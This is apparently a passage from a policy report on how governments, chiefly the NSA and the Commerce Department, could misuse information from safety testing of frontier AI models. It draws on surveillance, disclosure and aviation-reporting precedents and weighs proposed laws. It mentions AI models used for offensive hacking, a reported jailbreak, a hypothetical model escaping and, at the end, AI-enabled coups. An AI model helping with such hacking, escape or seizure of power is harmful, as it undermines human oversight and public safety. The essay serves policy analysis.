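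To use any of this in an operation, the agency needs a person or a model to carry it out. It can buy the same model after release, or try the techniques with a weaker model that it controls. There is no public evidence that an agency has gone all the way from a safety test to an attack. Each step is technically possible, and agencies already do some of them for other reasons.

### The NSA's two jobs

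One US general, Joshua Rudd, is responsible for spying, cyberattack and defence. He leads both the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, the part of the military that attacks foreign networks. His written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) before his confirmation also list the role of National Manager for national security systems. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), the National Manager examines classified government systems for weaknesses and can issue emergency directives to protect them.

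The June 2026 order on AI testing also made the NSA director responsible for deciding which models are dangerous enough to count as covered frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Wilson Sonsini (2026) adds that developers have little ability to challenge the decision because the record is classified. The NSA could also set the threshold low to get an early look at more models, although developers would still have to agree to hand them over.

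The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference in August, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that he didn't name the companies or say whether any had supplied an unreleased system, and notes that "access" could mean using a company's service, running a copy on government machines or testing security. The NSA also defends networks and needs to know what attackers can do, so Kosiba's remark doesn't show that the agency wants safety tests as a source of weapons.

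Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported in April that the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre had Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, did not. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA got full access in June, still without clear guidance from the White House. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the Commerce centre had reportedly been told by late June to stop publishing its test findings.

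The NSA's two jobs have damaged a civilian partner before. In 2006 NIST, the parent body of the testing centre, approved an NSA-backed method of generating random numbers for encryption. Cryptographers soon noticed that whoever chose certain numbers in the method could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. In 2013 the New York Times reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had planted the weakness. The NSA has never confirmed this, but NIST told people to stop using the method and later withdrew it. The case shows how an agency can use a trusted technical role to help its spies, though it concerned a published standard, not a confidential test.

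### What the NSA has done with Mythos

Most of what the public knows about the NSA's use of Mythos comes from unnamed officials. The best-supported use is defensive. A US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested the model together and found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems (*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Senator Mark Warner said Rudd had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the classified systems within hours. An official later told The Economist that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was a security exercise on internal networks.

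The evidence of offensive use is weaker. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to adapt Mythos. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* and Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* both describe the agency as already using the model offensively. But Tom's Hardware notes that the Financial Times's sources didn't know whether the engineers were helping with active operations, and only expected the model to be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran.

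In August the New York Times gave a more cautious account, which Defense One summarises. Current and former officials said that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. If this is right, the agency was at least preparing to use the model against rivals. Nobody has publicly confirmed a break-in that relied on Mythos.

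Even a confirmed break-in wouldn't necessarily be misuse of information from oversight. The NSA seems to have obtained Mythos as a customer and partner, before the June order on testing. Anthropic's rules for military users allowed offensive cyber operations, and the company reportedly sent its own staff to help. It would be different if the NSA had used access it received only for defence to carry out the break-in. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites an official who said the agency's own security testers got Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing flaws. There is no public evidence that they used it for anything else.

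The same article reports that some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5 in June, after the Commerce Department's export order. So while a model stays on the developer's servers, the agency can use it only as long as the developer and the rest of the government allow it.

According to Axios, the NSA's British counterparts have said they can use Mythos through the AI Security Institute, a government testing body. This might be a proper way to study threats, and nobody has reported what they do with the model. But a developer who lets a science department test its model may also be giving an intelligence agency access to it.

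### Rules that separate testing from use

The June order calls for limits on how agencies use the models they test, but it leaves the details to the unpublished framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework bars testers from passing what they learn to their agency's hackers.

Three days after the order, Trump signed a second document that works in the opposite direction. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs military and intelligence agencies to give their staff access to the most advanced models "without delay" and to share models with each other. It also calls for contracts that prevent companies from blocking or disabling systems that national security staff depend on, which would remove the kind of control Anthropic had over Mythos.

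Under the memorandum, the NSA's AI Security Center, which the NSA (2026) now calls the Super Intelligence Security Center, also helps willing companies protect their models. This could include joint attack exercises, vetting of staff and better data-centre security. The help is valuable against Chinese theft, but the NSA would also learn where a developer's defences are weak.

Neither document publicly requires the people who test a model to work separately from the people who use it, though NSPM-11 orders a classified annex that might. NSPM-11 replaced a memorandum from President Biden that had made the civilian testing institute the government's main contact for companies' voluntary tests. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that NSPM-11 kept the earlier memorandum's language on human accountability and civil liberties but dropped several layers of review before deployment.

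### China's 48-hour rule

The closest precedent with any data comes from China. Since 1 September 2021, companies have had to report security flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. The rule covers foreign companies that do business in China. It also restricts publishing a flaw before a patch exists and bars people from giving unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker.

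A central register of flaws can help defenders, because the ministry can warn power companies and hospitals. But companies rarely write and distribute a patch within two days, so the state usually learns of a flaw before it is patched.

*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced where the reports go. The ministry shares them with China's national computer emergency team, which protects networks. That team shares information with partners, including the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian spy agency behind many Chinese hacking campaigns. The study also listed Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the security company Topsec as partners, and both have past links to military hackers. The study is good evidence that hackers' employers can see the reports, but it did not follow a particular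 flaw from a company's report to an attack.

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2022 said that China-based state groups had increased their use of zero-days over the previous year, and listed five that they had been the first to use. Microsoft thought the increase probably reflected the first full year of the reporting rule. It was less sure of the mechanism, but said the rule might let parts of the government stockpile flaws.

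Microsoft's examples don't fit this explanation well. Attackers were using two of the five flaws, in software from SolarWinds and Zoho, in July and August 2021, before the rule took effect. A third, in Microsoft's Exchange email server, became known through a Chinese hacking contest in October 2021, and attackers were using it within days. The state could have learned of that flaw without a company report, and the company with a duty to report it would have been Microsoft itself.

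There are more general reasons for doubt. The security company Mandiant counted 80 zero-days in use worldwide in 2021, more than double the previous record, so Chinese groups were part of a larger rise. Mandiant and its owner, Google, attributed seven zero-days to Chinese state groups in 2022, 12 in 2023 and five in 2024. A large new supply might be expected to produce steadier growth. But these figures include only attacks that someone detected and could attribute. A better supply might also let hackers use flaws more freely, or save them for a war.

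Chinese intelligence already had a way to learn about software flaws before the 2021 rule. In 2017 the company Recorded Future found that a national database run by the Ministry of State Security published most flaws faster than its American equivalent, but was slow to publish some that hackers could use. The delay suggested that the ministry was checking those flaws for its own purposes first. The 2021 rule probably increased the number of flaws reaching the ministry, though nobody has measured by how much.

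Companies have reason to take the rule seriously. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, privately told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to keep records. Security researchers are supposed to report flaws this way. The Chinese ministry, which said it learned of the flaw from someone else on 9 December, suspended Alibaba Cloud from its information-sharing partnership for six months. Log4j wasn't Alibaba's product, so the rule arguably didn't require a report. Alibaba Cloud said it hadn't realised how serious the flaw was, and promised to comply better. Other companies presumably learned to report early, even when the duty was unclear.

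The rule deals with software flaws, and there is no public sign that Beijing uses it to collect test results from AI models. But Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing used AI models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to Help Net Security. If Chinese companies use models in this way, the rule, which once produced a modest number of reports, could give the state many more unpatched flaws than its hackers could use.

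### How the United States decides whether to disclose

American companies have no general duty to tell the government about flaws in their products. When a US agency finds or buys one, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the maker. The White House published the rules for this process in November 2017. An agency with a new, unknown flaw submits it with a recommendation to the NSA, which acts as secretary. Other agencies have five working days to agree or object, and a board that includes the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security departments as well as the CIA and the Pentagon settles disagreements. The rules favour disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The board reviews undisclosed flaws about once a year.

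At least on paper, this gives defenders a say, which the Chinese rule doesn't. The US government has also reported that it disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which it had considered in earlier years. It didn't report how many it kept secret. The US rules exempt flaws that a partner supplies under a confidentiality agreement, and that exemption might cover flaws supplied by AI developers.

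When a government keeps a software flaw secret, others can steal the tools that exploit it. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and warned Microsoft only in early 2017, after learning that someone had stolen its tools. Microsoft issued a patch in March, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool that exploited the flaw in April. In May, North Korean hackers used it in WannaCry, an attack that forced British hospitals to turn patients away. Most of the victims hadn't installed the patch, so earlier disclosure would have given them more time but might not have protected them all.

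The June 2026 order doesn't specify whether this process applies to its clearinghouse for software flaws, which the NSA was to help set up. Suppose a bank reports a flaw to the clearinghouse, and the NSA asks to delay the patch because a foreign ministry uses the same software. The NSA would be misusing a report the bank made for defence to help its spies. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public rules don't clearly forbid it.

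### What AI adds to domestic surveillance

Governments already hold a great deal of information about their citizens, including tax, travel and benefit records, communications they collected while spying on foreigners, and data they bought. In January 2024 Senator Ron Wyden released a letter in which the NSA confirmed it bought records of Americans' internet use from commercial brokers. Until recently, however, agencies couldn't afford to have people read most of this information.

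Suppose an agency holds 100 million private messages and wants to find people who are critical of the president. At ten seconds per message, reading them all would take about 278,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 139 people. At $50 an hour, this would cost almost $14 million. An AI model that needed 200 tokens (pieces of words) per message, at $1 per million tokens, would cost $20,000, though it would make mistakes. These figures are invented, but any plausible figures would show a similar difference in cost.

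Imbordino, an NSA official, said analysts would soon use AI to evaluate scattered pieces of information far faster than current methods, which can take days or weeks (Defense One, 2026). He was not describing surveillance of Americans, but the same tools would work on any records the agency holds, which helps explain why Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans. Because AI reduces the labor needed for analysis, fewer employees would have to agree to an abusive project, and fewer might report it. Warnings about AI-enabled coups raise the same concern.

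Oversight of developers could add to these records. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and politics. If the Super Intelligence Force makes companies report attempts to get round safeguards, some reports may identify users. Police would have good reason to want to know about someone asking for help with a nerve agent, but an official could also look for a journalist who had asked how to receive leaked documents safely.

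NSPM-11 bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and makes agency heads responsible for compliance. EPIC, an American privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to civil liberties. The ban is no stronger than the laws it refers to, so if a law allows an agency to buy location data, using AI to analyze that data may be lawful too.

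### How the FBI misused searches of Americans

In 2008 Congress added section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It let the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each person. In doing so, the NSA also collected messages that Americans sent to those foreigners. The FBI received part of the collection and could search it for an American's name or email address if the search was reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

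According to a court opinion from April 2022, released in May 2023, the FBI had made more than 278,000 improper searches, mostly in 2020 and early 2021. Its staff searched for 133 people arrested around the protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd. An analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, claiming that the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but Justice Department lawyers found that only eight of the names or other identifiers had strong enough links to foreign influence. Another person ran about 23,000 searches after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The people searched for were both left-wing and right-wing, so the searches don't look like an effort to help one party. Much of the misuse seems to have come from carelessness and a misunderstanding of the rules.

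Part of the cause was that when FBI staff searched their ordinary files, the system also searched the section 702 data unless they opted out. In 2021 and 2022 the bureau reversed this default, made staff write down a reason for searching for an American, and required a lawyer's approval for searches of 100 or more names at once. It also required senior approval for searches about politicians and journalists. In 2024 Congress wrote many of these changes into law.

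Searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 the next year, 57,000 the year after that, and 5,518 in the year to November 2024. The real improvement was smaller, because one investigation of foreign hackers accounted for well over half of the searches in the first year. But a fall this large suggests that the new rules and defaults worked.

The repair also shows a weakness that matters for AI. In 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that an FBI tool had let staff filter section 702 data by the people in a conversation, without treating this as a search that they had to justify and record. Officials discovered the problem in 2024 and shut the tool down. The rules covered a person typing a name into a search box. An AI system that reads everything in advance and then suggests whom to investigate might never run such a search,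 so the rules might not apply. This is an extrapolation from a problem that a much simpler tool caused.

The system partly corrected itself, because the searches left records, Justice Department lawyers checked them, and a court could demand changes. But the correction took years, and most of the people whose names the FBI had searched for never found out. If an NSA evaluator informally passed a test result to a colleague, there might be no record for anyone to check.

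### The case for giving governments early access

Supporters of early access argue that defenders need a head start, because criminals and foreign states will soon have similar tools. Semafor puts the best open-source models less than a year behind the frontier. If the NSA can test a model 30 days before others get it, the agency can repair military systems first and warn hospitals and banks. Its experience of attacking networks also helps it recognise which flaws matter.

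There is good evidence that the models help defenders. Of the flaws Anthropic has counted, it rates more than 33,000 as critical or high in severity. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency and its partner CERT-EU reviewed 27 software projects with AI. Maintainers assessed 88 of the potential problems from that review and confirmed 95 per cent as genuine. Poland's national response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in widely used router software. The maker issued fixes, and the team confirmed that these stopped attacks it had been seeing.

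The companies supplied most of these figures and stand to benefit from them. The figures mainly show the value of giving models to software makers and defensive agencies, which doesn't require giving them to an agency that also hacks. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the government act as a clearinghouse to help companies find and patch flaws. A civilian body could do much of that, but expertise is an obstacle, because the civilian testing centre has a very small budget and the NSA knows far more about attacking and protecting classified networks.

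The NSA has also used AI companies' discoveries to warn others. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that in December 2026 the NSA told agencies running national security systems to upgrade their encryption, citing recent findings by frontier developers. The warning helped protect the kind of secrets the NSA would want to read if they were China's. But the developers had already disclosed the findings, and at least one had announced its own, so the NSA had little chance to keep them for itself. A harder case would be a serious flaw that only the agency's testers knew about, and outsiders would probably learn of it only if the agency disclosed it.

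## Rules that could limit misuse

Governments already have rules about what officials may do with companies' secrets, and Congress is considering more for AI. Most of these rules stop one kind of misuse but not others. A ban on leaks, for instance, does not stop an official from using a developer's file to plan a takeover if he keeps the file to himself.

### Confidentiality

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal confidential business information learned through their work, unless another law authorises it. The text reproduced in NASA's *Disclosure of Confidential Information* covers anything learned "by reason of any examination or investigation", which would presumably include a test of an AI model. The penalty is up to a year in prison and loss of the job.

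To convict a federal employee under the Trade Secrets Act, prosecutors have to prove that the employee disclosed the information, according to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived manual for prosecutors. Officials can use a test result in a negotiation, or to choose the date of an order, without disclosing it. The company can't sue under the Act. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company may ask a judge to review a planned disclosure under general administrative law, but that helps only if the company hears about the plan in time.

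Prosecutions for disclosing confidential information are rare. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page from a research group that collects federal court records, lists two for the 2026 fiscal year. This may mean that officials seldom leak companies' secrets, that prosecutors seldom pursue those who do, or that prosecutors charge them under other laws.

The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that commercial information counts as confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer's test results would probably meet that standard if the government had agreed to keep them confidential. The exemption keeps competitors from getting the results through a records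 request, but it also keeps out journalists who might notice that an official had misused them.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires officials and outside experts to protect trade secrets and source code, ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. But the article doesn't clearly restrict the Commission to using the information to enforce the AI Act, whereas EU competition law does limit antitrust evidence to the purpose for which officials acquired it. The Commission got its powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026, so nobody yet knows how well Article 78 works for those models.

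### Purpose limitation

Purpose limitation is a rule that information collected for one purpose may not be used for another, so it covers officials who misuse information without leaking it. American census and tax laws include such rules. The American example closest to AI testing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that give the government "cyber threat indicators", meaning technical information such as a software flaw or a way around a security control. The protections include an exemption from antitrust law and confidential treatment of commercial information, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), by the Washington law firm Wiley Rein.

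The law lets the government use the indicators only for listed purposes, mainly protecting computer systems, responding to specific threats of death or serious economic harm, protecting children from serious threats, and prosecuting crimes such as fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. No federal, state or local agency may use them to regulate a company's lawful activities or bring an enforcement action over those activities.

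If a bank reports that hackers got in through a flaw in its software, a regulator can't use that report to fine the bank for something it did lawfully. But an exception lets the regulator use the report to inform new cybersecurity rules, and the regulator can still open a case if it hears about the break-in some other way. The bank would find it hard to prove that the case had started from the report.

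The law would cover little of what AI developers tell the government. A jailbreak might count as a way around a security control, but a capability score, a launch date or a customer list would not, and these are among the things an official could most easily use against a company.

Congress has also let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapse twice, for six weeks in autumn 2025 and for a few days early in 2026, according to *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* notes that the February renewal changed only the end date. In September Congress extended the law again, into December. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible,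 has held up a longer renewal over free speech concerns.

Industry groups told House leaders in July that Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws, would be "fundamentally at risk" without the US cyber threat-sharing law. Banks and utilities want the law renewed until 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). As of 23 November, the law was still due to expire on 11 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

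The lapses may have done little harm. Computer Weekly says that the first one seems to have had a limited effect on how much companies shared. Firms may have expected Congress to renew the law retroactively, as it did in February. But the protections haven't guaranteed that companies share much. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators passing through the department's automated system fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, when the law was fully in force.

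A copy of the 2015 law wouldn't suit AI safety reports, because regulators collect them partly to stop dangerous releases. A better rule would let safety officials use the reports for safety and forbid specific other uses, such as negotiating a contract, buying shares, choosing among competitors or planning espionage.

### Separating the people who know from the people who punish

Another approach is to give the information to a body that cannot punish anyone. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after misunderstanding the same kind of instruction, but their warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976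 NASA began collecting the reports instead.

In the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA staff remove names and other identifying details from reports before the FAA sees them. An FAA regulation bars the agency from using the reports for enforcement, except when they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of it from another source. The programme says it has received more than two million reports without revealing a reporter's identity.

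This is probably the most successful arrangement of its kind, but AI differs in two important ways. The FAA gives up little because it has other evidence of what aircraft do, such as radar records, but a government has few other ways to learn what happens inside an AI company. There are also so few frontier developers that removing names would do little to hide which company was involved.

NASA also has no use for a pilot's confession. The NSA couldn't fill NASA's role, because it would have many uses for a model that hacks well. The British AI Security Institute comes closer, because it isn't a regulator, and developers keep giving it access to models with their safeguards off. There is no publicly known case of British ministers using its results against a developer. But its lack of regulatory power doesn't stop its staff from passing results to colleagues in government who can spy or punish.

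The American testing centre, CAISI, isn't a regulator either, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the order against Fable 5. The same official therefore oversees both the testing and such orders. Stronger separation would require a director whom the secretary couldn't easily dismiss, a budget set by Congress, and a legal ban on sharing companies' results except for listed safety reasons. A bipartisan House draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have done some of this by writing the centre into law, with $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

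### Giving the information to several institutions

If only one office holds a test result, its officials can exaggerate it, bury it or use it secretly. That is harder when a court, a congressional committee, a state government, an allied country's AI institute or an outside auditor has the same result. For example, if the White House claimed a model was too dangerous to sell, Britain's AI institute might have run the same tests and found otherwise.

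Congress can help the public judge an agency's decisions by releasing its records. On 19 November, Lau and colleagues report, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, released Commerce Department records of chip exports. They showed that a Republican administration had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. But the records also showed how many chips individual companies were planning to buy, which was presumably useful to their competitors.

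A second recipient of the information may also misuse it, since legislators and state attorneys general are politicians. Outside auditors are further from politics, but they depend on whoever licenses them. If the licensing agency can close an auditor's business, the auditor may be reluctant to contradict the agency's claims about a developer.

### Published standards, reasons and deadlines

Michelle De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) appeared in August, just after the White House decided not to publish its framework for testing AI models. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release. She objects to leaving the review to officials' discretion, and thinks that developers, their customers and Congress should be able to answer these questions:

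1. Which models does the review cover?
2. How long can it take, and what happens if the time runs out?
3. Who chooses the organisations that get early access, and on what basis?
4. How can a developer challenge a decision?
5. What does the public learn, and when?

She points to export controls as a precedent for deciding what the rules cover. For decades the government has published the encryption key lengths and chip speeds at which these controls apply, while keeping its assessment methods secret. A similar public list of AI capabilities would make it harder to set a threshold that targets one company's weaknesses. An official who had seen every developer's scores could still propose a convenient threshold, but others could ask why he chose it.

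Companies can also design products around a published threshold. When the United States limited chip exports to China in 2022, Nvidia made versions of its chips that fell just under the limits, and the government had to tighten the rules a year later. De Mooy expects the same problem if the threshold is the amount of computing used in training, because a developer can stay below it or improve a model afterwards with little additional computing. She would use the amount of computing only as a first screen, followed by tests of what the model can do.

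De Mooy also wants a fixed maximum length for reviews. After that, the developer could release the model unless the government named a legal power to stop it and gave its reasons. The government would publish its criteria for trusted partners, of which she counts roughly 100. A developer that the government ruled against would get a written explanation and could appeal to a different authority. If officials failed to publish yearly statistics or report to Congress, an inspector general, who investigates misconduct inside an agency, would have to be told, and repeated failures could end the programme.

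These rules would help most against favouritism and secret pressure. They wouldn't stop the NSA from using a model for spying, because an agency can review a model on time, explain its decision and still keep the attack tools.

### The FRONTIER Act

A detailed proposal in Congress answers several of De Mooy's questions, but it may not pass. The sponsors of the Great American AI Act split their 269-page draft into separate bills. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven of them cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The draft's safety rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

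Any bill that doesn't pass by early January will expire with the current Congress. Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author, is rewriting this one, and her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Trump may veto a bill that restricts him. If everyone voted, Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the new House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

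As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require companies to report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary at the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Only staff who need to know could read the reports. State attorneys general could request these reports and those of the licensed auditors whom the largest developers would have to hire. Auditors would send each of their reports to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so neither could quietly change it.

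Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The secretary could issue a provisional order before finishing the assessment, but it would lapse within 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days unless the secretary renewed it with new findings. The secretary would have to tell Congress about any order within three days.

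An unusual clause in the bill also makes this procedure the only way for any official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block an order issued any other way. But an official could avoid the clause by giving a different reason, such as foreign access or the reliability of a military supplier.

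The bill is weaker on the use of information. It limits who may see incident reports, but not what those people may do with them. Its exemption from freedom-of-information requests covers auditors' reports but not incident reports, which would rely on the general exemption for business secrets. The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, so the bill barely covers a model that the NSA uses for hacking. The Commerce Department would collect the reports, license the auditors and issue the emergency orders, which is nearly the opposite of the NASA arrangement.

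### What the rules would have changed for Fable 5

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 is a useful test of rules to limit misuse, because officials acted quickly on a real concern, using some information the company had volunteered.

| Stage | What happened | What a rule could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Anthropic gave officials its lists of partners | A purpose limit could have stopped the NSA from using the lists to argue for export controls. The 2015 law would not have, because customers' names aren't cyber threat indicators. |
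| 11 June | Amazon told officials about a jailbreak | Independent testers could have tried to reproduce it before anyone with power over Anthropic acted. |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its models | Anthropic would have had written reasons and a chance to fix the problem or explain why it wasn't serious. |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The commerce secretary's letter arrived | A published standard would have told Anthropic which jailbreaks were serious enough to require withdrawal. |
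| 12 to 30 June | The two sides negotiated | The order would have stated the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would have had a copy by 15 June. |

Confidentiality rules would have changed very little, because the government mostly used what it knew without needing to publish it. Someone did tell reporters about the South Korean company on Anthropic's list. That disclosure might have been a crime if the source was a federal employee, but the source's identity isn't public.

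The FRONTIER Act would not have brought Fable back much sooner either. If the secretary had issued a provisional order on 12 June and Anthropic had asked for a hearing the same day, he would have had until 12 July to decide. Unless he then issued a final order, the provisional one would have lapsed seven days after his decision, by 19 July at the latest. Anthropic could also have applied to have the order lifted, and he would have had to answer within 14 days. If it had applied on Monday 15 June, his answer would have been due by 29 June, one day before the government lifted the controls.

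Anthropic could have brought only a constitutional claim in that time, because the bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one is issued. This may not be much worse than current law, since Congress has already exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review. The bill also doesn't say how much notice a developer must get, so a secretary might argue that 90 minutes was enough.

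A hearing would mainly have given Anthropic information. The secretary would have had to show the company everything he had relied on, which might have included Amazon's report and the basis for suspecting that a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak. He would also have had to prove that adequate evidence supported the order, and to claim that the jailbreak threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion of property. That would be hard to argue if the jailbreak exposed only minor flaws that other models could find.

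Written reasons helped Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute because Judge Lin could compare the official memo with the facts and find that it was wrong about how Claude worked. They didn't help in the appeals court in Washington, which upheld the Pentagon's other designation. Under all these rules, honest officials would probably still have restricted Fable, perhaps for fewer users or fewer days, and officials with a hidden motive would have left more evidence of it.

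### The costs

The most serious drawback of these rules is that they slow governments down. If a model is helping someone attack a hospital network, an hour's delay for a hearing could lead to deaths. The FRONTIER Act deals with this fairly well, because the secretary can act at once and explain the urgency in writing. Automatic release at the end of a review is riskier. A testing centre with $10 million a year might not have enough staff to finish in time, and a dangerous model could then reach the public. Allowing one short extension, with stated reasons, would reduce that danger.

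Sharing information with more people also makes leaks more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each office holding a confidential report has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 18 per cent with ten offices and about 64 per cent with 50, which is how many there would be if every state attorney general had a copy. It is therefore probably safer to send the full report to a few well-protected recipients and a summary to everyone else. Working jailbreaks should probably go only to the people who have to fix them.

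Publication can make companies less candid. A developer that expects its report to appear in a newspaper may have lawyers write it, leave out the embarrassing parts, or decide that the incident falls below the threshold for reporting. Publishing the government's decisions harms candor much less than publishing the companies' reports. The FRONTIER Act mostly follows this approach for incidents. The secretary would publish final orders with secrets removed, and Congress would get only anonymous totals.

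Promises of leniency would also weaken oversight if they covered serious misconduct. A pilot who misreads an instruction deserves some forgiveness for reporting it, but a company that ignored repeated warnings before its model escaped arguably doesn't. The aviation programme excludes crimes, accidents and deliberate violations, and an AI programme could do the same.

### Who enforces the rules?

An executive branch willing to misuse information may also be willing to break the rules against misusing it. The Justice Department enforces the Trade Secrets Act, and the president supervises the department and can pardon anyone it convicts. Inspectors general also depend on the president. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them.

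The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness. A company manager who wilfully disobeyed an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years, but an official who issued one in bad faith would face no penalty under the bill. The bill also gives state attorneys general the power to sue developers but not the federal government.

Rules limit misuse better when someone outside the executive can enforce them or when they take effect automatically. An order that lapses after 45 days ends without a prosecutor having to act, although a developer that depends on federal contracts might keep complying. A right to sue helps companies that can afford to sue, but only if they find out what officials did and judges are willing to question claims of national security. Rules could also require an agency to log everyone who opens a developer's file, and a court or congressional committee could later demand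 the log. The FBI's searches of Americans' messages came to light largely through records of that kind.

Rules also affect people below the president. If the White House asks a tester for a developer's results, she can refuse more easily when she can point to a law that makes handing them over a felony. IRS commissioner Johnnie Walters refused to investigate Nixon's enemies in 1972, even before Congress had passed such a law for tax records. That law was in force in 2025, but it didn't stop the IRS from sharing taxpayers' addresses with immigration officials.

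## Comparing state abuse with unchecked private power

Rules can make governments less likely to misuse information from AI companies, but they probably can't prevent misuse altogether. Whether governments should have access to that information therefore depends partly on what the access prevents. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, give the usual reasons for access. Companies know far more than governments about the technology and its risks, and may be reluctant to disclose a serious failure. Information about real incidents can also help settle arguments about how dangerous AI is and help governments prepare for the next incident.

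Outside visibility into AI companies matters for preventing abuses of power as well as for safety. If a few people in a company were using AI to escape the control of voters, courts and competitors, someone outside would have to notice in time to stop them. The same applies to a few people in a government. Letting a government see more of what companies do doesn't make the government easier to watch.

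### How a small group could seize power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes three ways AI could help a small group take control of a country. Each could begin in a company or a government.

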